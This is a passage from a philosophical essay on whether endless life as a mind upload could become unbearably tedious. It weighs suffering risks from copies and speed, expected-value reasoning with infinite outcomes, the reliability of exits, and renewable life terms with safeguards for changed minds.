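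Even the worst cases of solitary confinement last for decades, not centuries. Albert Woodfox spent most of 43 years in solitary confinement in Louisiana, and after his release in 2016 he wrote a memoir and campaigned against the practice. He had a cause and some hope of getting out. Prisoners in isolation suffer from loneliness, noise and fear of the guards as well as boredom, so their experience is good evidence about an upload shut in a bare room but weak evidence about one that has lost interest in its friends and theatres.

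People also adapt, at least partly, to lasting misfortunes. In a well-known 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 29 people paralysed in accidents how happy they were, on a scale from 0 to 5. Their average was 2.96, against 3.82 for a control group. Many people would have expected a larger gap. Later research that followed people for years, before and after they became disabled, found that much of the loss of happiness was permanent. Adaptation might therefore make tedium milder without making it harmless. However, *The Effect of Boredom on College Students' Meaning in Life* says that prolonged boredom can become increasingly distressing.

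An operator could also prevent an upload from adapting to the tedium at all. If someone restored it from the same backup every morning, each day would feel as bad as the first. The upload would never know how long this had been going on, which might spare it some distress.

### Duration, speed and copies

A *suffering risk* is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. Painful tedium could become one even if each hour of it was fairly mild, since

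$$\text{total lived time} = \text{number of copies} \times \text{running speed} \times \text{calendar time}.$$

Suppose a technician starts a copy of an upload in an empty virtual room on Friday evening, to test some software, and forgets to stop it. If it runs at 1,000 times human speed until Sunday evening, the copy lives through 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If the technician had started 1,000 copies, they would have lived through about 5,500 years between them.

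In a similar scene from "White Christmas" (2014), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a police officer sets the digital copy of a murderer to run at 1,000 years a minute and deliberately leaves it on over Christmas. At that speed, two days would last about 2.9 million years. Earlier in the episode, another copy refuses to run a smart home. A technician breaks her will by giving her six months with nothing to do, which takes only a few seconds for him, and she then begs for work.

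Running an upload at high speed is dangerous mainly because help comes too late. If an inspector visits once a week, an upload at human speed will wait at most seven days, but one at 1,000 times human speed could experience a wait of 19 years. Speed may not increase the total tedium, however. If each experienced year takes a fixed amount of energy and the supply is limited, a fast upload uses up its share sooner and experiences no more years than a slow one.

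Energy also limits how many copies anyone could run. About 117 billion people have ever been born. If they lived for 30 years on average, which is only a guess, humanity has lived about 3.5 trillion years in total. A billion copies at 1,000 times human speed would pass that total in three and a half calendar years. But if each needed 20 watts at human speed, as a brain does, and 1,000 times as much at 1,000 times the speed, a billion of them would need

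$$10^9 \times 1{,}000 \times 20 \text{ watts} = 2 \times 10^{13} \text{ watts},$$

which is roughly all the energy that humanity uses today. So tedium on this scale would require either far more efficient computers or a civilisation much richer in energy than ours.

There is also some doubt about how to count copies. If two machines run exactly the same bored mind in exactly the same room, some would say there is one experience with two physical bases. Bostrom argued in 2006 that there are two experiences, and so twice as much suffering. The doubt disappears once the copies diverge.

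Even if the total time spent bored is the same, it may matter how that time is divided. Suppose one upload spends 5,500 years in tedium, while 1,000 copies spend five and a half years each. If boredom gets more distressing as it goes on, the single long life is worse. If people adapt to boredom, the 1,000 shorter periods are worse in total, because the early years are the most distressing and every copy goes through them.

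### Can tedium add up to torture?

Some people think that no amount of boredom could be as bad as torture. The philosopher Larry Temkin similarly thinks that a very long life with two years of torture is worse than one with an extra mosquito bite every month, no matter how long the lives last.

Others think that badness adds up over time. On the simplest version of their view, the badness of an experience is its intensity multiplied by its length. If torture scores 1,000 and tedium scores 1, then 1,000 years of tedium are as bad as one year of torture, and an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would live through them in one calendar year. The scores are invented, and nobody knows how to measure them, but if tedium scores anything above zero, a long enough life of it would be as bad as a year of torture.

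A stronger argument for the same conclusion doesn't need scores for everything. It goes like this:

1. A year of torture is bad, but two years of pain nine-tenths as intense would be worse.
2. Four years of pain nine-tenths as intense as *that* would be worse still, and so on.
3. After 66 such steps, the pain is less than a thousandth as intense as the torture. Suppose that it is now no worse than tedium.
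4. If each stage is worse than the one before, the last is worse than the first.
5. So enough years of tedium are worse than a year of torture.

The last stage lasts $2^{66}$ years, or about $7 \times 10^{19}$. That is billions of times the present age of the universe, but much less than the physical limits allow.

Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step. Temkin doubts the fourth, and thinks that "worse than" might not carry over from one end of a chain to the other. This is hard to accept, since a person with such preferences could prefer each of several options to the next and the last to the first. There might instead be a threshold somewhere along the chain, so that pain above it is worse than any amount of pain below it. Extreme pain seems different in kind, because a person suffering it would give up anything to make it stop. But two pains just either side of the threshold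 would feel almost the same, and it would be odd if the slight difference between them could outweigh any difference in length.

A third reply is that further years of tedium count for less and less. If each year is 1 per cent less bad than the one before, an eternity of tedium is only

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

times as bad as its first year. On the scores above, that is equal to about five weeks of torture. This is reasonable if the upload is adapting and really does feel better each year. If it feels exactly the same, the view has a strange consequence. Year 1,000 would matter about 23,000 times less than year one, so there would be almost no point in rescuing the upload from it.

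We should be careful about trusting our intuitions here, because people are bad at taking duration into account. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water got slightly warmer but still hurt. When the researchers let them choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one because it ended less painfully, even though it involved more pain overall.

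If people can ignore half a minute of their own pain, they may feel that a trillion years of tedium isn't so bad partly because they can't imagine a trillion years. That doesn't show that the total is as bad as torture, and people who try to imagine endless tedium may picture something worse than the real thing, such as an eternity of wanting to scream. But if we can't imagine such a long time, we have less reason to dismiss the chain of steps just because its conclusion sounds absurd.

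### Unamuno's preference for hell

The Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno thought that everyone longs for immortality. He said that it was better to live in pain than to cease to be in peace, and even the torments of hell seemed less terrible to him than nothingness. If he was right about his own preferences, he would have chosen inescapable tedium over death.

Williams would answer that wanting to stay alive is not enough by itself. Unamuno would also need something to live for, and hell would not give him that.

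Unamuno could reply that he wants existence for its own sake, and that this desire is as good as wanting to finish a novel. He might even call it better, because it can never end by being satisfied, as a novelist's desire does when she finishes her book. If it also never faded, it would be a counterexample to Williams's claim that every categorical desire runs out. An upload with Unamuno's temperament might be bored by everything in its world and still be glad to exist.

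Unamuno's desire to go on existing even in hell might not survive being there. He formed it without having experienced hell, and people with severe and lasting pain do sometimes want to die. Others cling to life in terrible conditions, so it would be wrong to insist that he must have been mistaken about himself. But if he was, he could discover this only after it was too late to choose differently. His preference is a good reason to let him stay, but not to prevent anyone from leaving.

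### The conditions for a large-scale harm

Tedium would become a catastrophe only if an upload became bored, found the boredom painful, could not leave and got no relief, and if this happened to a great many uploads or lasted an extremely long time.

| Condition | Why it matters | How strong the case for it is |
|---|---|---|
| No exit | The upload cannot end its tedium | Strong: whoever controls the machine and the backups can refuse |
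| Fixed environment | Nothing new can arrive from outside | Strong for a bare room, weak for a rich world |
| No editing | The upload cannot relieve its boredom | Speculative: nobody knows whether such edits are possible |
| Neglectful operator | Nobody notices or intervenes | Plausible: people already abandon computer systems |
| Hostile operator | Someone wants the upload to suffer | Possible, but there is no evidence of how common it would be |
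| Many copies or extreme length | Mild suffering adds up | The arithmetic is sound, but whether anyone would do it is speculation |

The first condition needs little argument beyond the fact that uploads would be software. The second is more complicated. A closed world makes it easier to run out of interests, but an upload could also tire of an open one if Gorman is right that boredom depends on which interests a person can take up. The experiments on people left alone and the reports from prisons support only the claim that a bare environment would be painful. The claim that a rich one would eventually become painful still depends on Williams's argument.

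Editing an upload could prevent the harm or make it worse. A hostile operator could stop the upload from adapting, forgetting or going numb, and so keep it in the painful form of tedium forever.

Most operators would probably have no reason to want bored uploads. Those running millions of copies to do dull work would even have a selfish reason to keep them interested, since boredom makes workers careless and, as the Association for Psychological Science warns in *I'm Bored!*, may cause serious accidents. Editing the boredom away would raise the worries about Peer and his table legs, but it would not produce mass suffering. Punishment is a more likely motive for tedium. Tedium would be cheap to impose, leave no marks and take very little calendar time, and a government that thought it humane might impose it for longer than any prison could.

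Neglect could leave an upload in misery without anyone having a motive to harm it. An operator might go bankrupt and leave an automated system running, or a fund set up to keep an upload safe might go on paying for electricity after everyone who knew about the upload had died. The fund would protect a happy upload from being shut down, but it would also keep a miserable one alive, and good investment returns would prolong the misery.

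## Choosing an endless life without knowing how it will go

A woman deciding whether to upload her mind would want to know whether she would eventually find endless life tedious. Williams thinks everyone would, and some of his critics think hardly anyone would. If it depends on the person, she needs to know whether she is someone who would.

Gorman argues that someone choosing an endless life can't find out in advance whether she would enjoy it. To enjoy it, she would need either a project that never ended and never stopped interesting her, or the ability to take up forgotten pursuits again without finding this futile, even if she suspected she had exhausted them before. Her life so far gives her little evidence about whether she would have either. Forty years of happy painting would be weak evidence about whether she would still enjoy it in year 40,000. Even if she loves rereading old novels,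 she has never had to rely on rereading for her reason to stay alive.

Many people feel confident anyway. Larry Temkin noticed that defenders of immortality often admit that other people might get bored, but deny that they would themselves. The philosopher Frances Kamm told him that she never tires of art museums, and Derek Parfit told him the same about *The Marriage of Figaro*. They were no doubt sincere, but they had only a few decades of experience to go on.

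Someone choosing an endless life can't ask anyone what it is like, and may have no way out if she hates it. A 20-year-old doesn't know whether she will enjoy being 80 either, and few people think she should worry much about it. But she can talk to people who are 80, and her life will end even if she hates old age. Gorman concludes that it would be irrational to feel confident about either accepting or refusing an endless life.

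### Dracula's offer

The philosopher Laurie Paul's idea of a transformative experience helps explain why thinking harder wouldn't settle the matter. Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) describes such an experience as one that can't be known in advance and that changes what a person cares about. A transformative choice is a choice about whether to have such an experience.

Paul imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. He comes at midnight, gives you a few moments to decide, and won't ask again. You have toured Romanian castles and talked to his followers, who all recommend it. A friend who has already accepted says he knows you well and you will be very happy, but you have to become a vampire to understand why.

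People usually make big decisions by picturing each future and asking which they would prefer. According to *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Paul assumes that we do this by projecting past experiences into the future. That method fails if the future is unlike anything in our past, or if we will judge it by different standards when we get there. Advice from the friend who has become a vampire has the same defect, because his preferences are now those of a vampire. Paul adds that Dracula's kiss may have twisted them.

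This goes beyond ordinary uncertainty. A gambler doesn't know how a coin will land, but she knows how much she would like to win. In a talk that accompanies *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book, Paul uses the example of the durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. Someone who has never tasted one can't say how much she would enjoy it, so she can't compare it with pineapple. Not much depends on what she has for breakfast, so she can order the durian out of curiosity.

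An endless life is harder to know about than a vampire's because nobody ever finishes one. An upload that had enjoyed a million years could describe them to a newcomer, but it would know no more about its own next billion years than Gorman does.

Elizabeth Barnes replies to Paul that we can rationally avoid some things, such as being eaten by sharks, without knowing what they are like. Beglin applies this reply to giving up one's mortality. The reply gives a good reason to avoid inescapable tedium, but an endless life might or might not lead to tedium. It therefore helps someone deciding about an endless life only if they can form some idea of the odds.

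Paul also restricts her argument to people who choose based on how their lives would feel. Someone who wanted to live for 10,000 years to finish a dictionary of every human language could have a good reason to upload even if she had no idea how it would feel. But if she signed up for eternity, she would also be choosing all the years after the dictionary was done.

Paul advises people to choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become. This is reasonable for having a child or emigrating, but it seems reckless for an inescapable existence, because the discovery might take a thousand years and the person would have to live with the result forever.

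### When both outcomes are infinite

Suppose she somehow learned the odds. The usual way to evaluate a gamble is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. A gamble with a 97 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 3 per cent chance of losing 1,000 has a value of 97 − 30 = 67, so it is worth taking.

Gorman considers an elixir that makes a person unable to die, and supposes that an ordinary good life is worth 100:

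| | She would become permanently bored | She would stay interested forever |
|---|---|---|
| Take the elixir | −∞ | ∞ |
| Refuse it | 100 | 100 |

A 3 per cent chance of an infinitely bad outcome is still worth −∞, and a 97 per cent chance of an infinitely good one is still worth ∞. Together they come to

$$0.97 \times \infty + 0.03 \times (-\infty) = \infty - \infty,$$

which has no defined value. The sum is just as undefined if the chance of tedium is one in a trillion, or if it is 97 per cent. The method therefore can't tell a very good bet from a terrible one.

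Blaise Pascal's wager raises similar problems. Pascal argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies the finite cost of religious belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* notes that the infinite reward outweighs everything else only if no competing outcome is infinitely bad. Even without such an outcome, the reasoning has odd results. According to *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, several critics have pointed out that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has the same infinite expected value as believing. By this reasoning, a coin toss for endless happiness would be as good as a guarantee of it.

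Some philosophers blame the mathematics. The symbol ∞ stands for a single size, so doubling it or halving it makes no difference. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, replace it with surreal numbers, a system in which an infinite number ω can be halved, doubled or subtracted like any other. A 90 per cent chance of ω and a 10 per cent chance of −ω are then worth 0.8ω. By the same method, Gorman's gamble is worth

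$$0.97\omega - 0.03\omega = 0.94\omega,$$

which is more than 100, so she should drink the elixir.

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) uses a related system, the hyperreal numbers, to measure endless streams of value. A life worth 1 a year forever has a total value of ω, and a life worth 2 a year forever has a total of 2ω, whereas the standard theory gives ∞ for both. Ord's method can also rank lives that go bad. If a life is worth +1 a year for 1,000 years and −1 a year forever after, its total is 2,000 − ω. If it goes bad after only 100 years, its total is 200 − ω, which is correctly lower.

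These systems make the calculation possible, but someone still has to estimate the values that go into it. If a tedious year is $k$ times as bad as an interesting year is good, Gorman's gamble is worth $(0.97 - 0.03k)\omega$. That is positive if $k$ is 32 and negative if it is 33, and nobody knows even roughly how bad endless tedium would be. The value of the ordinary life also makes no difference to the comparison. Even if that life were worth a billion, the gamble would be worth more when $k$ is 1, at $0.94\omega$, and a person might reasonably refuse to stake a wonderful life on that calculation.

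The universe may not allow any machine to run forever, which would also avoid infinity. If the longest possible life is $10^{50}$ years, every value is finite and the sum has an answer, but that answer still depends almost entirely on what happens in the longest lives, however unlikely they are.

### What an exit does to the sum

An exit limits how much of the bad outcome a person has to live through. Suppose life is worth +1 a year for 1,000 years and −1 a year afterwards. An upload with a working exit leaves after 1,000 years with a total of +1,000. Without one, the bad years cancel the good ones by the age of 2,000, and every later year makes the total worse.

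Now suppose that there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the exit fails, and that the upload would then have to live through a million bad years. The expected value of the whole life is

$$1{,}000 - 0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.$$

An exit that works 999 times out of 1,000 sounds reliable, but the small chance of failure is enough to cancel a thousand good years. More generally, if the good period is worth $G$, the bad period could last $D$ years and the exit fails with probability $p$, the life is worth having only if

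$$p < \frac{G}{D}.$$

The tolerable failure rate therefore shrinks as the possible duration grows. With $G$ at 1,000, it is:

| Possible bad years | Highest tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million |
| $10^{50}$ | 1 in $10^{47}$ |
| Endless | none |

Surreal numbers don't help with the last row, because the gain is finite and any ordinary fraction of ω is still infinite. They do help if the life might stay good forever. Without an exit, the gamble would then be worth taking only if the chance of such a life were better than even. With an exit that fails one time in 1,000, a chance of about 1 in 1,000 would be enough, because the endlessly good life would only have to be more likely than a failed exit.

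It would be very hard to show that an exit was reliable enough. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an inspector would have to see about 3,000 uses without a failure. For a failure rate below one in a million, it would take about three million uses. Even then, a good record under one operator is weak evidence about the next operator, or about what a government might order in 500 years.

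The calculation compares the life with a value of zero, not with an ordinary life the person could have had instead. It also assumes that a tedious year is exactly as bad as a good year is good. If the tedium is numb and counts for nothing, a failed exit does no harm. If each tedious year is ten times as bad as assumed, the tolerable failure rate is a tenth as high.

It also assumes that tedious years add up. If each one counted 1 per cent less than the one before, the life would be worth 900 even with no exit. So a person who rejects this assumption can accept exits that are much less reliable.

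The calculation also assumes that a failed exit is never repaired. If someone repaired it after 100 years, the expected loss would fall from 1,000 to 0.1. Regular inspections by people who can make repairs might therefore do more good than a slightly better exit.

Finally, expected value doesn't reflect how the outcomes are spread out. Of every 1,000 uploads that accept, 999 gain 1,000 on average and one loses 999,000. Many people would refuse a bet like that even if the odds were somewhat better than fair, and Beglin's demand that boredom be unthinkable is an extreme form of this caution. The failures might also happen all at once. If one operator runs a million uploads, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that 1,000 of them get trapped, or that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them do.

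### Trying it and seeing

The philosopher Mark Walker thinks we should find out by experiment whether very long lives are boring. Fight Aging!'s *Comments Requested on Superlongevity and Boredom* (2006) quotes his proposal to let people at least double their lifespans and see what happens. He argues that the benefits of the experiment greatly outweigh the drawbacks.

Walker told io9, in *Would it be boring if we could live forever?*, that people can work out only so much psychology by reflection alone. He mentioned Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 and said she never got bored. He still expects some people to tire of life and opt out, leaving a population less prone to boredom. *Superlongevity and utilitarianism* (Walker, 2007) adds that the happiest people are the most likely to choose a longer life.

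This selection would raise average happiness but make the results misleading. Suppose that 1,000 uploads begin, 900 leave out of boredom within 1,000 years, and the remaining 100 are delighted. A survey of residents would find that everyone was happy, but a newcomer's chance of joining them would be one in ten, or less if the first 1,000 were unusually cheerful. The researchers would have to record everyone who left and why.

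Walker's experiment involves people who age slowly or not at all but can still die, so they aren't trapped. The experiment would be a poor reason to accept an inescapable existence, because a volunteer who disliked the result couldn't stop. With a reliable exit, though, a trial answers much of Paul's worry by replacing one irreversible decision with a series of smaller ones. Trying a century of digital life is then more like ordering the durian, although it is a much larger commitment.

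Uploads could also gather evidence unusually fast. At 1,000 times human speed, volunteers would reach the age of 10,000 in ten calendar years. A person could also send a copy ahead and ask it to report back. The copy would know her far better than Dracula's converts could, but like them it would have changed, and it would be a separate person who had to endure any tedium. If she tried it herself, restoring her from a backup would undo a bad trial but erase her memory of why it was bad.

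A trial can never show that the rest of an endless life will go well. Suppose that each century has the same unknown chance of being good, and that we start with no idea what it is. By a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after $n$ good centuries the chance that the next $m$ will all be good is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After ten good centuries, this gives a 92 per cent chance that the next one will be good, a 52 per cent chance that the next ten all will be, and about a 1 per cent chance that the next thousand all will be. Real centuries would not be so uniform, but the example shows why a good record can justify choosing another century without justifying eternity. Thomas Nagel argued much as Fischer does, starting from the choice of one more week and concluding that he would be glad to live forever, but a good record supports only choosing another week.

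### Terms that must be renewed

The operator could therefore make staying depend on an upload's answer to the once-a-century question, which was meant to help apathetic uploads leave. An upload would live for a limited term, such as 100 lived years, and the operator would pause it unless it agreed to another. It could still leave during the term, since otherwise an upload that became miserable in the first year would have to wait out the other 99.

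The advantage of this arrangement is that the upload stops if the renewal system breaks, whereas it would keep running if an exit broke. Suppose the renewal system fails once in 1,000 times and deprives the upload of another 1,000 good years. The expected loss is one year's worth of value, compared with 1,000 for the failed exit. The loss from a failed renewal may also be temporary, because someone can restart a paused upload.

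Renewal also deals with neglect. An independent trustee could hold the upload's money and release enough for one term at a time. If everyone forgot about the upload, the machine would stop when that money ran out, though the trustee would need to set aside a little for storage. This would not stop a hostile operator who had its own electricity and was willing to forge renewals.

Beglin considers whether someone who gave up her mortality could escape boredom by becoming permanently unconscious, and replies that this seems very similar to death. Similarly, pausing an upload effectively ends its life if nobody will ever restart it. The contract should specify who may restart a paused upload and for what purpose.

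The right length for a term depends on the upload's priorities. Under 100-year terms, an upload whose life turned bad just after a renewal, and who couldn't use its exit, would lose nearly 100 of the 1,000 it had gained. One-year terms would cut that loss to about 1, but the upload would have to decide every year whether to go on living. The contract should measure the term in lived time, because a century lived at 1,000 times human speed takes only five weeks of calendar time.

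### Who speaks for a changed mind?

Suppose a woman uploads at 40 and leaves an instruction to pause her if she ever loses interest in her family. At 3,000 she has lost interest in them, loves mathematics, and wants to keep living. Doctors face a similar conflict when a patient who asked not to be kept alive with dementia seems content after developing it.

The 40-year-old knows what she valued, but she has never been 3,000. The 3,000-year-old, like Paul's vampires, knows what her life is like, but the process that made her content may also have changed the standards by which she judges it. So neither woman can settle the question just by claiming to know better.

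The present self should probably decide in ordinary cases. She is the one who would lose her life, and her younger self doesn't usually have the right to end it because she later took up mathematics. The earlier instruction could still call for an independent review, particularly if somebody had edited her. She should need no one else's agreement to refuse renewal, although she might ask a friend to check later that she had meant it.

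A critic could object that the self who renews may not be choosing freely. Peer would agree to another term as long as his exoself kept him fascinated by table legs. Williams noted that even intellectual inquiry can become a "compulsive diversion", so a mathematician might renew every century out of habit, long after she had stopped getting anything from her work. If an operator has edited its residents to say yes, repeated renewals add no evidence that their lives are worth continuing.

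Making a pause the default reduces the influence of habit a little, because someone who never decides to continue will stop. But signing the renewal form can become a habit too. A better safeguard would be to interrupt the routine before each renewal, perhaps with a year in a different place among people who live differently. If the mathematician returns to her work because she missed it, her habit looks more like devotion. But if she returns in distress and can't say what she wants from the work, somebody should offer her help before she signs again.

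Interrupting the routine would not undo edits to an uploaded resident's mind, so the trustee would need a record of every change. The trustee should not accept a renewal if the operator had altered the resident's wish to leave. If she had chosen the edit herself, as Peer did, it would be harder to overrule her. She could specify in advance which edits she would accept and which should lead to a review.

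Some captives would get past all of this, which matters more if they are miserable. A contented captive may be missing a better life, but she isn't suffering through the million bad years that made a failed exit so bad. A miserable captive who keeps renewing, like an addict who keeps buying the drug, is in much more danger. So a reviewer should ask how she has felt during the term as well as whether she wants another.
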